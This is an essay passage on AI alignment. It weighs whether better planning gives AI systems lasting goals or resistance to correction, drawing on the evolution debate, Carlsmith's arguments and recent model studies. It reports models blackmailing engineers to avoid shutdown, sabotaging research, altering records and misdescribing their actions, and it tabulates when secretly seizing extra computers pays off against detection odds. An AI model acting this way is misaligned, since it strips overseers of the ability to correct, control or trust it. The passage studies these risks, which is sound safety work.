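Jacob Cannell is more optimistic than Sotala. He argues in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* that humans are an evolutionary success, since our population is more than 10,000 times what one would expect of a typical great ape species. He adds that if clever species often lost interest in reproducing, we might have found the ruins of earlier civilisations whose builders died out.

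His critics replied that selection favours genes that become more common relative to other genes, whatever happens to the total population. Suppose a gene gives its carriers slightly more young than other members of the species, but each copy slightly reduces everyone's number of young. The gene will spread even if the species eventually dies out. By this relative measure, people do much less than they could. A man who wanted to spread his genes as widely as possible would be eager to donate to a sperm bank, yet most men never do. Cannell considers the choice of measure a detail, because humans haven't failed by any reasonable standard. But the population grew largely because people developed farming and medicine for reasons other than spreading their genes, so its size is little evidence about what they want. The missing ruins are also weak evidence, since we know of only one species on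 Earth that has built cities.

These disputes are mostly about whether an AI will keep the aims its developers intended, but they also bear on premise 5. Neither side has found a basic desire that people acquired just by becoming better planners. Better planning let people pursue old desires in new ways, sometimes with results that no one would have predicted from the original function of those desires.

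### When means become ends

Planning could still lead to new lasting goals less directly. In *Utilitarianism*, John Stuart Mill observed that people first want money for what it buys, but some come to want it for itself. A miser keeps saving long after he has any use for the money. Mill thought the same could happen with power and fame.

In Lind's simulations, a simple learner came to value a stone because it led to food. Access to computers, or staying switched on, might similarly keep helping an AI that planned many different tasks to succeed. If training rewarded those successes, the AI might come to seek access even in tasks where access didn't help.

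This is probably the best human support for premise 5, but planning is only part of the cause. Most people who find a hammer useful don't come to want hammers for their own sake. For that to happen, the learner also needs rewards that make the useful thing attractive in itself, rather than just teach the learner when to use it.

### Do human planners accept correction?

People accept a lot of correction. Pupils rewrite essays, and footballers leave the pitch when the referee sends them off. Some people even ask for help changing what they want, such as smokers who go to a clinic to lose their craving. People can also obey too readily. In Stanley Milgram's 1963 experiment, 26 of 40 volunteers followed instructions to give another man electric shocks up to the highest switch, marked 450 volts. The shocks were fake, and some volunteers probably suspected it.

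Changing a person's deepest values is another matter. If a doctor offered parents a pill that would make them happier but indifferent to their children, most would refuse. They would judge the future with the pill by the values they have now, and it would look terrible. An AI with standing aims could have the same reason to stop developers from rewriting them. A pupil, by contrast, usually accepts correction because it helps with something the pupil already wants, such as passing an exam. (Upbringing does change people's values, but it starts before they are in a position to object.)

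People also tend to accept correction from those who can punish them for refusing. A footballer who ignores a red card, for example, faces a ban. Rulers whom nobody could remove have often been much less willing to accept criticism. Human deference is therefore encouraging evidence about an AI that people can still restrain, but weaker evidence about one that could easily overpower them.

In 2021 Ngo suggested that developers could train an AI on a lot of data rewarding obedience. He guessed that by default this would produce a constraint about as strong as the human survival instinct, which people sometimes override but seldom ignore. Yudkowsky asked whether he meant as strong as the human instinct to maximise genetic fitness, which people don't have. He expected strong training for obedience to produce things that correlated with obedience in training, not obedience itself. Ngo answered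 that our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness, so selection couldn't have directly given them the goal of maximising it. A language model, by contrast, learns what obedience means from human writing. This helps developers but doesn't remove the difficulty, because a model can know what obedience is without being obedient. Ngo himself mentioned the main alternative people worry about, an AI that learns to do whatever will get a high rating.

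### How human do safe motives have to be?

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith accepts that an AI's motives may be strange, but doubts that this makes disaster nearly certain. He wrote his essay on the question, partly a reply to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, shortly before he joined Anthropic. He agrees that an AI would need almost exactly the right values if it were going to remake the world according to them. But he thinks developers should instead build AIs that follow instructions and refuse to take power, and that these can be safe with much stranger motives. Image classifiers, similarly, make some mistakes that no person would make but can be reliable enough to use.

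Carlsmith distinguishes two ways an AI might become ambitious, one of which is by accident. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI with a large mixture of preferences will probably have at least one that it can never fully satisfy, and so will always have a use for more matter and energy. Carlsmith replies that an AI might not have such a mixture, and that even if it did, a slight wish for more would not always be enough to make it try to take over. It would also have to weigh how content it was with the alternative, how much it minded breaking the rules, and how bad failure would be.

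Suppose an AI finishes its task 90% of the time if it obeys the rules. If it secretly takes over extra computers, it finishes 98% of the time when no one catches it, but fails if someone does.

| Chance that someone catches it | Success if it breaks the rules | Success if it obeys |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.90 × 0.98 ≈ 88% | 90% |
| 1% | 0.99 × 0.98 ≈ 97% | 90% |

With a 10% chance of detection, the AI is better off obeying even if it has no objection to breaking rules. With a 1% chance, it gains about seven percentage points by breaking them, but it would still obey if it disliked rule-breaking more than it valued that gain. If it could take over without any risk, only its dislike of doing so would protect people. Carlsmith thinks Yudkowsky and Soares generally assume an AI that could take over with almost no risk, and that the first very useful AIs may not be able to.

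Carlsmith takes more seriously the possibility that developers might make an AI ambitious on purpose. Companies will want AIs that work towards results several years away, but they have much less reason to want one that cares about the whole universe for the rest of time. An AI that watches other AIs for suspicious behaviour may not need long-term aims at all. An AI could work on a long project because someone told it to, without valuing the result for its own sake.

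For this to be safe, the AI has to ask only whether its present action follows its instructions. Carlsmith compares it to a person who refuses to lie now even if the refusal will lead to five lies later. Such an AI would let people switch it off, whereas one that tried to follow as many instructions as possible over its lifetime would have a reason to prevent its own shutdown.

Carlsmith admits that this might fail. An AI that is forbidden to lie but is very good at reaching distant goals may look for a harmful method that doesn't count as lying. Strange motives would also make it harder to predict what the AI will do in unfamiliar situations. So persistence can still lead an AI to look for ways around a rule against resisting correction, even if it has no standing aim of its own.

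### The motives of current models

Today's models sometimes deceive people or resist shutdown in tests. Carlsmith thinks they mostly do so to finish a task, to serve a recognisable value such as being helpful, or because they have slipped into a different character. In some cases, survival or power may have become an end in itself. He had not yet seen especially worrying cases of models turning against people to pursue strange long-term goals, though he warned that this could change fast.

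*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) investigates why older Claude models, in fictional tests, sabotaged research or blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. The researchers think the main cause was a gap in safety training, which had consisted mostly of ordinary conversations. When a model had to act on its own, it seemed to fall back on what it had learned in pre-training about how AIs behave in stories. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse in one test when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. If the researchers are right, these motives came largely from human writing rather than from planning itself.

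Their attempts to fix the problem varied in effectiveness. Training on about 10,000 examples in which the AI resisted a similar temptation reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also gave ethical reasons for the choice, it fell to about 3%. In a much smaller set of conversations, the user faced a dilemma and the AI only gave advice. Training on these worked about as well and also improved results on a broader set of tests. In another experiment, training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, together with stories about well-behaved AIs, cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%.

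Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found in *Model Spec Midtraining* that two models given identical alignment training could end up with different values, depending on which description of its intended character each had read beforehand. This fits Soares's view that good thinking doesn't determine a mind's goals. It also means developers have some chance to influence those goals without making the model less capable.

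That influence is unreliable, however. After Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios much like the blackmail test, the model blackmailed almost nobody in that test. But Kutasov and colleagues found that in situations far from its training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which never trained on those scenarios. Despite the progress on blackmail, agents in Anthropic's follow-up case studies of simulated workplaces altered records, hid a code change or mislabelled a transcript.

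Developers also still find such problems in their newest models. In September 2026 OpenAI dropped its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, according to the Reuters report in CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026) reports that tests had found the model could go beyond a user's instructions and then describe its actions inaccurately. A model could do this because it pursued the task too hard, because it had some aim of its own, or partly by mistake.

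One way to tell persistence from a standing aim would be to end the task and give the model an unrelated one, with an opportunity to continue the first. A merely persistent model should drop the first task, while one with a standing aim might keep pursuing it while appearing to do the second. But a model with a standing aim might also wait if it suspected a test.
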